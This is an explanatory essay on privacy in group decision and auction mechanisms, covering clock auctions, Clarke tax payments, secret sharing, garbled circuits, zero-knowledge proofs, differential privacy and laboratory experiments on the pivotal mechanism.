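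In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, Milgrom and Segal study clock auctions in which a buyer lowers the prices it offers to sellers round by round. Sellers who are still willing to sell when prices stop falling win without ever stating their minimum price. Milgrom and Segal call this property unconditional winner privacy. According to *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022), they also showed that only clock auctions have it. Gao and Tang quote a passage in which Milgrom and Segal add that this privacy may attract bidders who would find it hard to work out their exact valuations.

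Gao and Tang prove that, for a single item, the rising-price auction reveals less to the auctioneer than the sealed second-price auction does, and no more to the bidders.

Two agents choosing between two options can use the same method. The group raises a price in steps and asks each agent whether it would still pay that price to get its preferred option. Agent 2 drops out at a price of 2, so agent 1 gets option 2 and pays 2, which equals the Clarke tax. Nobody learns that agent 1 would have paid up to 6.

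This stops working when several agents are on the winning side. Suppose agent 1 prefers option 2 by 3, while agents 2 and 3 each prefer option 1 by 2. Option 1 wins by 4 to 3. Agent 2's tax is agent 1's 3 minus agent 3's 2, so whoever calculates it has to use the strength of agent 3's preference, even though agent 3 is a winner. In the sale of a painting, the winner's valuation never enters anyone's payment, because there is only one winner.

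### Privacy without a trusted party or cryptography

A rising price still reveals the losers' valuations to whoever runs the auction. In *(Im)Possibility of Unconditionally Privacy-Preserving Auctions*, Brandt and Sandholm ask whether the bidders could run an auction themselves by exchanging messages over private channels. Their standard, unconditional full privacy, requires that even if all the bidders but one pool what they know and have unlimited computing power, they learn nothing about the remaining bidder beyond what the result and their own bids imply. Brandt and Sandholm assume that everybody follows the rules, which makes their impossibility results stronger because privacy is harder to achieve when bidders cheat.

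Revealing only the outcome is difficult even when two agents vote on a proposal that either can veto. If agent 2 vetoes, the proposal fails however agent 1 votes, so agent 2 must not learn agent 1's vote. Agent 1 therefore can't send any message that depends on its vote until it knows that agent 2 isn't vetoing. Agent 2 is under the same restriction, so neither can send the first such message.

The same obstacle arises whenever three of the four combinations of two agents' inputs lead to one result and the fourth leads to another. For example, if one of three voters is certain to vote for option 1, option 2 wins only if both of the others choose it. In their paper on voting, Brandt and Sandholm use this pattern to prove that no protocol with unconditional full privacy exists for veto voting, plurality voting or seven other common schemes. They report that this result extends to every rule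 that is not a dictatorship, never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, and never makes an option do worse because it gained support. Brandt and Sandholm (2005) consider the most general case, where the voters' rankings produce a ranking for the whole group, in *Unconditional privacy in social choice*.

The obstacle also appears when two agents with opposite preferences must pick the efficient option. Suppose agent 1's preference is worth 2 or 4 and agent 2's is worth 3 or 5. Agent 2 gets its way in three of the four combinations, and agent 1 does only when the values are 4 and 3. The agents can't find out who cares more without also learning something else. But if the result includes the strength of the weaker preference, the rising price computes it with full privacy, because that number no longer has to stay secret. Although the Clarke tax payment exposes agent 2, including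 it in the result makes a private procedure possible.

A first-price auction for an item can also meet the standard if the bidders run it among themselves as a descending auction, which reveals only the winner and the price. Brandt and Sandholm prove that this takes up to 2^v − 1 rounds when a bid has v binary digits, and that no private protocol is faster. Bids in whole dollars up to about a million need 20 binary digits, so the auction can take more than a million rounds.

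The second-price auction meets the standard only with two bidders. With three, suppose the first bids 3 and each of the others bids 1 or 2. The price is 1 only if both of them bid 1, which is the veto problem. Brandt and Sandholm show that making bids anonymous doesn't solve this. The private version they found hides the highest bid but publishes all the other bids without names. If the bidders trust that fewer than half of them will collude, any auction or voting rule can be run privately.

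Agents can easily add up their numbers privately. Each agent splits its number into random shares that add up to it modulo a fixed number, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock, and sends one share to each of the others. Each agent then publishes the sum of the shares it holds, and these sums add up to the total.

Groups can use this method to choose a joint outcome. In the three-agent version of the example, the agents would learn the total cost of each option, 24 and 22, and choose option 2 without seeing one another's costs. Agent 1 could subtract its own costs of 10 and 4 to find the other two agents' totals, 14 and 18, and then work out its Clarke tax of 4. Nobody else could check that tax without knowing agent 1's costs. The method also reveals the totals, which isn't necessary for announcing the choice, and with only two agents, each could use them to work out the other's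 costs.

### Asking only what the outcome requires

Haupt and Hitzig use a less demanding standard that allows a central designer, who may question agents one at a time. A contextual privacy violation occurs when the designer can tell apart two possible valuations of an agent that would have led to the same outcome, given everyone else's valuations. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (2026) treats winner privacy as this standard applied only to the winners.

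A privacy violation is provably unavoidable whenever several agents could have changed the outcome together but none of them could have done so alone. Suppose three people all vote yes on a proposal that needs a majority. The designer can stop after asking two of them, which keeps the third person's vote private. But neither of the first two votes could have changed the outcome alone, so learning them violates those voters' privacy. The designer has to choose whose privacy to protect, and can protect people by asking them last.

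Haupt and Hitzig, in *Supplemental Appendix*, extend the voting example to choices on a scale, such as the height of a flood wall. Each person has an ideal height and likes others less the further they are from it. The rules in question pick the middle one of the proposed heights, sometimes after adding fixed extra votes. Haupt and Hitzig prove that all of them cause violations, apart from possibly the two that always choose the highest or lowest proposal. (Veto voting, which has the same structure as those two, fails Brandt and Sandholm's test.)

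Among sales, the first-price auction can avoid violations entirely, but the second-price auction cannot. For the second-price auction, Haupt and Hitzig propose an ascending-join auction, which starts with two bidders and brings in another at the current price whenever one drops out. A bidder who joins late and leaves at once reveals only that its valuation is below that price. Their December 2025 revision covers sales of several identical items and treats each agent's first question and the order of asking as the designer's main choices. Gao and Tang point out that a bidder can infer something about the others from when it is asked to join, so a designer who worries about what rivals learn may prefer an ordinary rising-price auction.

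How the trading auction performs on this test depends on whether the outcome includes the payment. If it does, the example contains no violation, because either the payment or the winning option would have changed if agent 2's preference had been worth less than 1 unit or more than 3. If only the chosen option counts, the listener learns too much, because option 2 would have won for any preference of agent 2 below 7 units.

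The test shows whether the designer learned something unnecessary about an agent, but not how much. Suppose a decision depends only on whether one person's valuation is exactly 100. A designer who first asks whether it is 1 and then whether it is 100 causes violations at the same valuations as one who asks for the exact valuation. To distinguish such cases, Haupt and Hitzig use a finer comparison, under which one procedure is less informative than another if the second makes every distinction the first makes. They trace this comparison to Segal (2007), which studies how much agents must communicate to carry out a choice rule.

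### How much the agents have to reveal

Ephrati and Rosenschein studied this question for software agents in 1992. *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* describes their aim as letting agents keep some preferences secret while still reaching the best choice for the group. Their 1993 paper also spreads vote counting over several agents, so that fewer of them need to know how any individual voted.

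A few answers are often enough to identify the efficient option. In the two-agent example, the group can ask whether agent 1 would pay 4 to have option 2 and whether agent 2 would accept option 2 in return for 4. If both say yes, option 2 is efficient, and the group learns only that agent 1's preference is at least 4 and agent 2's is at most 4. Calculating the Clarke tax would require more information, since the tax depends on the exact strength of agent 2's preference.

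With more agents and options, the equivalent proof is a set of personal prices. Every agent faces a price for each option, the prices for each option sum to zero over all agents, and each agent confirms that the same option is its best at its own prices. Adding these comparisons shows that the option is efficient, as in the proof for multibidding. Nisan and Segal proved in 2006 that any exchange of messages that establishes an efficient choice also reveals prices that support it.

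For four aircraft and 24 landing orders, such a set contains 3 × 23 = 69 independent numbers. Fully disclosing the aircraft's preferences would take 92 numbers, 23 for each aircraft, so in the worst case only a quarter of that information stays private.

The worst case is a tie between all 24 orders. Suppose two different sets of valuations both produce such a tie and the same transcript. Each aircraft's messages depend only on its own valuations and what it has heard, so the transcript would also be the same if one aircraft had its valuations from one set and the rest had theirs from the other. If that aircraft's preferences differ between the two sets, neither of these two mixtures is a tie, and any order that is best in one is worst in the other. The transcript leads to a single choice, which must be wrong for at least one mixture. Every tied set of valuations therefore needs its own transcript,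 and specifying such a set takes 69 numbers. When one order is clearly best, rough answers may be enough to identify it.

The trading auction searches for supporting prices by trial and error. When the example ends, agent 1 would pay one unit under option 2 and receive one under option 1, and agent 2 would do the reverse. Both prefer option 2 at these prices. Proving that option 2 is efficient requires showing only that agent 1's preference for it is strong enough and agent 2's preference for option 1 is weak enough. A listener also learns that agent 2's preference is at least one unit, which the proof doesn't need.

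## Cryptography and added noise: what they are proved to protect

Agents in the trading auction reveal information because they must act in public. With cryptography, they can report their full costs in hidden form, and the group can calculate the result without disclosing anything else. The result may still reveal a cost, and preventing that requires something other than encryption, such as making the choice partly random. The group will then sometimes choose the wrong option.

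### Splitting costs into random shares

Agents can add up their costs privately with random shares, as described above. In the three-agent version of the example, option 1 costs the agents 10, 7 and 7. Suppose they add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Agent 1 draws two random numbers below 100, here 81 and 67, and chooses 62 as the third because 62 + 81 + 67 = 210, which ends in 10, its cost. Agent 1 keeps 62 and sends one of the other two shares to agent 2 and the other to agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 split their own costs in the same way.

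| | Share for agent 1 | Share for agent 2 | Share for agent 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 62 | 81 | 67 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 15 | 44 | 48 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 90 | 23 | 94 | 7 |
| Sum | 67 | 48 | 9 | 24 |

Each agent publishes the sum of its column. The three sums add up to 124, so the total cost of option 1 is 24. The agents repeat this with new random numbers for option 2, get 22, and choose option 2. The modulus must be larger than any possible total, or a true total of 124 would look like 24.

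Agent 2 received 81 from agent 1, but would have been just as likely to receive 81 if agent 1's cost had been 3 or 50. Agents 2 and 3 can pool their numbers and work out agent 1's cost, but they could also do that by subtracting their own costs from the total. More computing power wouldn't help them, because the shares contain no other information. Brandt and Sandholm credit the method to Benaloh.

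### What the Clarke tax needs besides sums

The Clarke tax also requires the group to compare the totals to choose an option, and then to compare them again with each agent left out in turn. In the example, only agent 1 changes the outcome, and it owes 4.

Leaving an agent out is easy, because everyone can omit its shares from their sums. Comparing the options' totals is harder, because random shares don't preserve order. The published sums for option 1 were 67, 48 and 9, and those for option 2 might be 5, 71 and 46. Nobody can tell which total is smaller without adding the sums, which reveals both totals.

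But the agents don't need both totals to work out their taxes. Chen, Chong and colleagues show in *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* that the winner's lead over the other options is enough. Agent 1 prefers option 2 by 6, and option 2 leads by 2, so agent 1 pays the excess, 4. With more than two options, an agent compares the winner with each losing option and pays the largest excess. However, agent 1 can still infer from the lead that the other two agents together prefer option 1 by exactly 4.

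To hide the lead as well, the group must compare numbers that nobody sees. Brandt and Sandholm proved that this is impossible without any assumptions when the group is only choosing an option. The group must therefore assume either that certain participants won't collude or that certain calculations are too hard for anyone to do. The research project *Secure Computing, Economy, and Trust* developed a general method for arithmetic on hidden whole numbers, including comparisons, and its prototypes suggested that the method was practical for real auctions.

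### An auctioneer and an issuer who must not collude

*Privacy Preserving Auctions and Mechanism Design* (Naor, Pinkas and Sumner, 1999) divides the calculation between two parties. The auctioneer runs the procedure and deals with the bidders. The auction issuer, typically a bank or another established company, prepares an encrypted program that calculates the result.

The simplest such program decides a vote in which either of two agents can veto a proposal. The issuer draws two random strings for each agent, one meaning yes and one meaning no, and two more for the result. It then builds a table with four rows, one for each combination of votes. Each row contains the result string for that combination, encrypted with the two matching vote strings. The issuer shuffles the rows. The auctioneer receives one vote string for each agent, which lets it open only one row. It can't tell whether the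 strings mean yes or no, so if the proposal fails, it doesn't learn who vetoed it. Two agents can't hold this vote between themselves with unconditional privacy.

Larger programs chain many such tables, using the result string of one table to open the next. A few tables can add or compare two binary digits, so a long enough chain can total each option's costs and pick the option with the lowest total. Cryptographers call the chain a garbled circuit. Naor and colleagues mention the Clarke tax as one use for it and describe the circuit that picks the option with the highest sum as quite simple.

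The auctioneer still has to get the right string for each binary digit of each report, but neither it nor the issuer may learn the digit. For each digit, the bidder makes two padlocks, one for 0 and one for 1, using a method that lets it have the key to only one of them. It sends the padlocks to the issuer and the key to the auctioneer. The issuer locks each string with the matching padlock and sends both to the auctioneer in random order. The auctioneer can open only one and doesn't know which digit that string represents, and the issuer doesn't know which one was opened. This procedure is called proxy oblivious transfer.

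If the auctioneer and the issuer collude, they can read every report, because the auctioneer knows which strings arrived and the issuer knows what they mean. If they don't, neither learns more than it would if a fully trusted person had done the calculation, even if several bidders collude with it. The issuer does learn how many bidders there are. Each bidder sends its messages for the issuer through the auctioneer, encrypted so that the auctioneer can't change a bid or reuse it in a later auction.

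Naor and colleagues provide three checks. The first is a signed table from the issuer that lets anyone recognise a genuine result string, which the auctioneer can obtain only by running the program. The second is a signed list of fingerprints of the messages the issuer received, so that bidders can confirm that their bids counted. The third is on the issuer, which must supply several copies of the program. The auctioneer picks half for the issuer to unlock, inspects those and runs the rest. This will probably catch an issuer that cheats, and Naor and colleagues think two copies may be enough, because a single discovery would ruin the issuer's reputation.

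These checks do not detect an issuer who swaps the strings for 0 and 1, as Juels and Szydlo explain in *A Two-Server, Sealed-Bid Auction Protocol*. In binary, agent 1's cost of 4 for option 2 is 0100. If the issuer swaps the strings for the first digit, the program reads 1100, which is 12. In the two-agent example, the total for option 2 then rises from 13 to 21, and option 1 wins with 17.

Juels and Szydlo fix this by making the issuer commit to both strings beforehand, in a random order that it also commits to. The bidder splits its digit into two random halves and gives one to the auctioneer and the other to the issuer. The halves and the committed order let the auctioneer work out which of the two commitments the issuer must open, but not which digit the bidder chose. The fix adds some work for the auctioneer and the issuer. Bidders compute much less than before, so they could bid from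 a low-power device. Either company can still stop the auction by refusing to continue.

For a second-price auction with 1,000 bidders and a million possible bids, Naor and colleagues estimate that the program takes up about 6 megabytes. The transfers account for most of the computing, and their number depends on how many binary digits the bidders enter. The 1,000 bidders enter 20 digits each, or 20,000 in total. Four aircraft that each report a 20-digit cost for each of 24 landing orders enter 1,920. But ten aircraft choosing among 3.6 million orders would enter more than 700 million, unless they can describe their costs more briefly. They can in the waypoint model, because an aircraft's urgency and the public arrival times determine its cost for every order.

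### Hidden rules with a proof

Naor and colleagues assume that everyone knows the rules, and they hide the reports. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, hide the rules instead, because these can also contain secrets. A buyer who knows how a seller sets the best price can work backwards from the price to the seller's costs. In a group decision, the designer might give some members' valuations more weight than others' and prefer not to publish the weights.

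The designer could leave the rules with a trusted person, but that person can leak private information. Goethe once asked a publisher to make an offer for a poem and left his minimum price with his lawyer. The sale would go ahead only if the offer was at least that high. The lawyer told the publisher the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that much.

Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The designer first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed version of the rules, and a proof that the rules have certain properties, such as making honest reports the best strategy. The agents then report their valuations. Without ever unsealing the rules, the designer announces the outcome with a second proof that it follows from the rules and the reports.

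To seal a price, for example, the seller writes it in binary. Everyone knows two large random numbers, g and h. For each digit, the seller picks a secret random exponent, raises g to that power if the digit is 0 or h if it is 1, and publishes the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. The result looks equally random either way. To change a digit later, the seller would need to write the same published number as a power of both g and h, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. According to Canetti and colleagues, a smartwatch can run the calculations for such simple cases.

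The guarantee covers only what the proofs reveal, and the outcome may reveal more. Canetti and colleagues mention a weighted Groves mechanism, with the function h_i set to zero, in which a single outcome and the agents' reports together reveal all the weights. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 2 and values the winning option at 5, and agent 2 has a weight of 1 and values it at 4. The weighted total is 14. Each agent receives the other's weighted value divided by its own weight, so agent 1 gets 4/2 = 2 and agent 2 gets 10/1 = 10. An agent's valuation plus its payment always equals the weighted total divided by its weight. The sums here are 7 and 14, so agent 1 has twice the weight of agent 2.

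The agents still report their valuations openly to the designer, which keeps their choices simple. Canetti and colleagues argue that hiding the reports as well, without a trusted person, gives agents more ways to act and weakens the case for honesty. With the random shares, for example, if agent 3 publishes its sum for option 1 last, it can work out the total of 24 before anyone else. If the group has already calculated the total of 22 for option 2, agent 3 can publish 6 instead of 9, which changes the total for option 1 to 21 and makes it win.

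If the group still charges the Clarke tax correctly, agent 3 pays 4 to save 2, so it has no reason to do this. But the proof that honest reporting is each agent's best choice assumes that the other agents' reports are fixed, and agent 3's report now depends on theirs. If agent 1 expects its numbers to affect agent 3's report, honesty may no longer be agent 1's best choice. The agents could prevent this by sealing all their sums before opening any of them, although agent 3 could still refuse to open its own.

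### What encryption leaves open

A secure calculation uses whatever numbers the agents enter. If the group simply picks the option with the lower total, agent 2 can still enter 14 instead of 9 for option 2, and encryption makes the lie harder to detect. Agents still need an incentive to report honestly, such as the Clarke tax.

The tax can disclose what the encryption hid. In the two-agent example, agent 1's tax of 2 equals the gap between agent 2's costs. With three agents, agent 1's tax of 4 is the sum of agent 2's and agent 3's preferences. An outsider learns only the sum, but agent 2 can subtract its own 2 to find agent 3's. Private payments don't solve this, because agent 1 sees its own tax. Naor and colleagues accept that some information leaks even if a fully trusted person does the calculation.

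Encryption can also weaken over time. The padlocks and garbled tables rely on calculations that are too hard for today's computers. Brandt and Sandholm note that people once trusted 512-bit keys for RSA, a common encryption method, but no longer do. Someone who records the encrypted bids may be able to read them years later. This matters little for the cost of one delayed flight, but it may matter a lot for a firm whose bids reveal how its technology works. Random shares don't have this weakness if the agents deliver them in a way nobody can record.

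### Making the choice partly random

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about one agent, even to someone who already knows every other agent's report. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of reports v and v′ that differ in only one agent's report, and for any set S of results,

Pr[result in S, given v] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S, given v′]

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, and no report can raise the probability of any result by more than 10.5%. Suppose an observer thinks two possible valuations of an agent are equally likely. After seeing the result, the observer can be at most 52.5% confident in either.

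A rule that doesn't use chance can meet this standard only by ignoring all the reports. If two sets of reports lead to different winners, we can turn the first set into the second by changing one agent's report at a time. One of those changes must switch the winner, which raises the new winner's probability from 0 to 1.

The exponential mechanism of McSherry and Talwar (2007) avoids this by choosing at random in a way that favours better options. Each agent reports a value between 0 and 1 for each option. If W(r) is the total for option r, the probability that r wins is proportional to

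exp(ε × W(r) / 2)

With two options and an ε of 0.1, the better option wins with the following probabilities.

| Lead in total value | Probability that the better option wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

One agent can change each option's total by at most 1, so each option's exponential changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Dividing an exponential by the sum of all the exponentials gives that option's probability, and the sum also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

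The method is useless for two agents. If each unit of cost in the two-agent example counts as 0.1 of value, option 2 leads by 0.4 but wins only 50.5% of the time. With an ε of 10 it would win 88% of the time, but one agent's report could then change a probability by a factor of about 22,000, which leaves effectively no privacy protection.

For larger groups, *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) gives a general limit on the loss. With probability 1 − β, the total value of the chosen option falls short of the best by at most

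(2/ε) × ln(number of options / β)

For 24 options, an ε of 0.1 and a β of 5%, this is about 123. Four aircraft have a combined value of at most 4, so for them the limit rules out no outcome. For 10,000 voters, it is 1.2% of the highest possible total. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) states a limit half as large, but the formula for the probabilities contradicts it. If the better of two options leads by 37, the smaller limit implies that the worse one wins at most 5% of the time, but under the formula it wins 14% of the time.

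The loss grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so the method can handle long lists. A council that funds 10 of 50 proposals has about 10 billion choices, but the loss is at most about 520. In a city of 100,000 people, that is about half of one percent of the maximum total value. Huang and Kannan use the example of choosing sites for new hospitals, where valuations are sensitive because people who want a hospital nearby are more likely to be ill.

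Under differential privacy, choosing a joint outcome is easier than dividing resources. Suppose a mechanism assigns 1,000 different items to 1,000 people who want one each. There are so many possible assignments that the limit on the loss is about 118,000, but the total value can't exceed 1,000, so the limit guarantees nothing. Huang and Kannan prove that no other differentially private mechanism does well either, even if it isn't truthful. To keep the loss below a tenth of a unit per person, ε must grow with the logarithm of the number of people. Assigning items is harder because each person's item has to reflect that person's own preferences, while a joint outcome reflects everybody's and comes from a list of options that doesn't get longer as the group grows.

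### Payments that keep reports honest

McSherry and Talwar's version has no payments, so an agent with a mild preference can still gain a little by claiming a strong one. Huang and Kannan found payments that make honest reports best on average. They start from the fact that the exponential mechanism picks the lottery over options that maximises

average total value + (2/ε) × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a lottery spreads its probabilities. The mechanism maximises this sum because the sum for any lottery equals a fixed number minus 2/ε times that lottery's distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the exponential one. This distance is never negative, and is zero only if the two lotteries are the same. Huang and Kannan borrowed the argument from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how the particles of a gas spread over energy levels.

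*Privacy and Mechanism Design* suggests thinking of the entropy term as the valuation of an extra participant who cares only about randomness. The mechanism then chooses the best lottery for everybody including the extra participant, so the Clarke tax works as usual. Let W_−i(r) be the total value that the other agents report for option r. Agent i pays

p_i = (2/ε) × ln Σ_r exp(ε × W_−i(r) / 2) − (average of W_−i) − (2/ε) × entropy

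The first term is the most that the others and the extra participant could get without agent i. The other two terms subtract what they get with agent i. The payment is therefore the loss that agent i's report causes them. It is never negative, so some money still leaves the group. As ε grows, the entropy term disappears and the payment becomes the ordinary Clarke tax.

For example, suppose that valuations run from $0 to $1,000, ε is 0.1, and 100 other agents are evenly split between options A and B. Another agent values A at $500 and B at nothing. If it reports these values, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 50.6%. That increase is worth $3.12 to the agent, which pays $1.56 and so gains $1.56. If it claims to value A at $1,000, A's chance rises to 51.2%, worth $6.25, but the agent pays $6.25 and gains nothing.

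The agent pays $1.56 even if B wins, so it benefits from taking part only on average. Huang and Kannan show that no useful private mechanism can avoid this. If a mechanism leaves nobody worse off, an agent that values nothing never pays. If an agent that values something sometimes pays, the probability of a payment rises from zero to a positive number. Privacy allows that probability to change by at most a factor of e^ε, and zero multiplied by any such factor is still zero.

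The payments depend on the reports, so they also need to be private. Huang and Kannan add random noise to them and send each agent its bill over a secure channel. The noise they prove sufficient has a spread on the order of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, this could mean noise of around $10,000 on a payment of $1.56. The noise averages zero, which is enough for an agent who cares only about averages, but few people would accept such a bill.

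Differential privacy also relies on someone trustworthy to collect the reports and draw the lottery. Naor and colleagues' circuit could do this instead, because it can run any calculation of moderate size, including one that uses random numbers. The encryption would then hide the reports from whoever runs the mechanism, and the lottery would limit what the result reveals.

### Agents who dislike disclosure

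An agent that gains only $1.56 from an honest report may value its privacy more than that. McSherry and Talwar presented differential privacy as a way to make lying unprofitable, since no single report can change the outcome much. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz replied that agents then gain equally little from honesty, and gave an example in which lying is always an agent's best choice.

Xiao built mechanisms that are both exactly truthful and differentially private. He then counted disclosure as a loss to each agent, equal to the amount of information the result contains about the agent multiplied by how much the agent values its privacy. With this loss included, he found that honesty could stop being the agent's best choice.

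*Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky, 2011) objects to Xiao's measure with an example about a sandwich. Alice asks Bob whether he prefers rye or wholewheat. Bob is equally likely to prefer either and doesn't want her to know. If he answers honestly, he discloses one full bit of information by this measure. If he answers at random, he discloses nothing but gets the wrong bread half the time. But Alice hears each answer half the time in both cases, so she can't tell them apart unless she knows which strategy he is using. Xiao later switched to a different measure.

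Nissim and colleagues assume only that each agent knows an upper limit on how much disclosure could harm it. Because no mechanism can satisfy people who value their privacy without limit, their mechanisms make honesty the best choice only for people who value privacy less than a set threshold. Everyone else gets only differential privacy, which also protects the fact that they are above the threshold. That fact can be sensitive, since people may value privacy more when they have something to hide. The threshold rises as the group grows, and under mild assumptions about how people value privacy, almost everyone falls below it.

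These mechanisms need a way to reward individual agents for honesty. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a poll asks which of two magazines people prefer, and each respondent gets a copy of the magazine they named. Such individual rewards are harder to arrange with a joint outcome, because everyone gets the same outcome.

### An election with a secret random number

Chen and colleagues show that agents who value privacy can still have a reason to vote honestly when the joint outcome is their only reward. In their election between candidates A and B, the officials draw a secret integer r with probability proportional to exp(−ε|r|), so values near zero are the most likely. A wins if its lead over B is at least r. The officials announce only the winner. If ε is 0.1, a candidate who leads by 10 votes wins about 82% of the time, and one who leads by 100 votes almost always wins.

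They assume that a voter loses little privacy from a result that would have been about equally likely however that voter had voted. For any value of r, if changing one vote wouldn't change the winner, the voter gets the same result and the same loss of privacy either way, because outsiders see only the winner. If it would change the winner, an honest vote elects the voter's preferred candidate. So honesty is best as long as electing that candidate is worth at least twice the largest privacy loss from any result. A small enough ε ensures this, and ε doesn't need to shrink as the electorate grows.

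Voters can still have a reason to be honest in a lopsided election. A single vote almost never changes the result, so honesty gains the voter very little, but the result also reveals almost nothing about the vote. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected effect of a false vote on the voter's privacy shrinks in proportion to that vote's chance of changing the result. By the same reasoning, voters have no reason to stay at home, because staying at home can only help the other candidate.

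The random number lowers the number of voters who get their preferred candidate by less than 1/ε from the maximum on average, however large the electorate. When ε is 0.1, that limit is 10 voters, but the proof gives a tighter limit of about 2.

The same idea works for choosing a place along a road, such as a single bus stop for several towns on a highway. Each person votes for a location and wants the stop as close as possible. Without noise, the group can choose the middle vote, and nobody can bring the stop closer by lying. Chen and colleagues add a random number of imaginary voters to each town, averaging about 20 per town when ε is 0.1, and pick the middle vote. Honesty remains the best choice as long as the distance between neighbouring towns matters to people at least twice as much as the largest privacy cost.

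For any other list of options, Chen and colleagues add noise to the Clarke tax. Agents report whole-number values from 0 to M. The mechanism adds random noise to each option's total and picks the option with the highest result. It then publishes the winner's lead over each option that came within M of it, which is all the agents need to calculate their payments. If no option came that close, nobody owes anything and the mechanism publishes no leads.

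This version places much stricter limits on how much agents can value privacy. According to the proof, honesty is best on average if the largest privacy cost, F, satisfies

2F × (number of options) × (1 + 2M × e^(ε / number of options)) ≤ 1

With an M of 10, F must be below about 0.012 for two options and about 0.001 for 24, on a scale where the strongest preference is 10. These are sufficient conditions, so agents may still be honest at higher privacy costs. The noise also grows with the number of options. With 24 options, an M of 10 and an ε of 0.1, the noise is typically around 2,400, so the mechanism needs thousands of agents to choose well.

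The result holds only on average because publishing the leads may occasionally harm an agent's privacy by more than the outcome benefits it. Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding this risk by charging expected losses instead, as in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme. Such a payment doesn't depend on what the others report, so collecting it reveals nothing about them. However, the group's members must again have the same accurate beliefs about one another's valuations.

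## Laboratory experiments with people

The proofs about payments assume that agents understand the rules and bid in their own interest. To test whether people do, experimenters assign the valuations themselves. They privately give each subject a value for every option, such as $9 for a certain project, and afterwards pay the subject in cash the value of the option the group chooses, plus or minus any transfers. Because the experimenters know everyone's valuation, they can check whether the bids were honest and whether the group chose the efficient option, which nobody can check in a real negotiation.

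*The Impact of Incentive Payments on Outcomes for Common Experimental Methods* (Rosch, Fooks and colleagues, 2019) traces the conditions for such experiments to rules that Vernon Smith set out in 1982. Subjects must notice how their payments depend on what they do, and the payments must matter more to them than anything else that could affect their behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter.

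### Unanimity and side payments

In an early test of a group decision, the Auction Election of 1977, Smith used preferences that majority voting can't resolve. The values below are an illustration with six voters and three proposals.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 (each) | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Voters 3 and 4 (each) | −2 | 5 | 2 |
| Voters 5 and 6 (each) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
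| Total | 18 | 16 | 16 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by four votes to two. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore determines the result, even though A is the efficient choice.

Smith gave his voters a cycle of this kind and asked them to bid privately on the three proposals. A proposal needed every voter's consent, but the voters who gained from it could compensate those it harmed. In the illustration, voters 3 and 4 would veto A unless they were paid at least 2 each, which voters 1 and 2 could easily afford. Voters had a reason not to bid too greedily, because a group that failed to agree on the best proposal missed the largest gain.

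Four of the five groups chose the best proposal. Groups picking at random would do at least this well only about 4.5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But all five elections required unanimity, so we can't tell from them whether that requirement helped.

In *An Experimental Analysis of Unanimity in Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, Banks, Plott and Porter (1988) tested two ways of paying for a public good, direct contributions and an auction, each with and without a unanimity rule. The auction did better than direct contributions, and unanimity lowered the efficiency of both. The effect of unanimity agrees with Mailath and Postlewaite's theory, in which vetoes block worthwhile projects. A veto protects each member from a loss, but it also lets one member hold out for better terms or reject a good plan by mistake.

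### Honest bids under the Clarke tax

Under the Clarke tax, each agent's best strategy is to be honest whatever the others do, so no one has a reason to hold out. Experimenters usually call it the pivotal mechanism, and in most of their experiments on it a group decides whether to accept a single project.

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the rules to groups of 5 or 10 people, each of whom knew only their own value. Fewer than 10% of the bids were honest. The researchers had expected some dishonesty, but not this much, and did not settle on an explanation. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) found that 16% of bids were honest when subjects received only an explanation of the rules, and 47% when they also received tables of what they would earn. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, adds that people seldom bid their true value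 in second-price auctions either, and usually bid too much.

Mori and Kawagoe explain this by noting that, in any particular situation, some false bid always earns as much as the honest one. In the two-agent example, agent 1 prefers option 2 by 6 and agent 2 prefers option 1 by 2. Agent 1 pays a tax of 2 whether it claims a preference of 3, 6 or 600. Claiming 600 hurts agent 1 only if agent 2's claim lies between 6 and 600. For instance, if agent 1 claimed 600 and agent 2 claimed 8, agent 1 would pay 8 for something worth 6. A subject who never meets such a case cannot learn from experience that honesty is safer.

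The mechanism can also settle on an inefficient option. Suppose agent 2 claims a preference of 10 for option 1 and agent 1 claims to be indifferent. Option 1 wins and nobody pays. Agent 1 would have to pay 10 to change the result but would gain only 6, and agent 2 already has what it wants. Neither can do better by changing its claim alone, so this is an inefficient Nash equilibrium. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) count such equilibria among the main drawbacks of truthful mechanisms and call a mechanism secure if all of its equilibria lead to the intended outcome.

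Secure mechanisms exist for some choices on a scale. Suppose two neighbours are building a flood wall, and each loses the square of the difference between the wall's height and their ideal height. They build to the average of their two reported heights, and each pays the square of the difference between that average and the other's report. If one neighbour's ideal height is 4 metres and the other reports 8, an honest report leads to a 6-metre wall and a total loss of 4 + 4 = 8. Reporting 6 metres leads to a 7-metre wall and a loss of 9 + 1 = 10. Misreporting by e metres adds e²/2 to a neighbour's loss, whatever the other reports, so large false reports are noticeably worse than honest ones.

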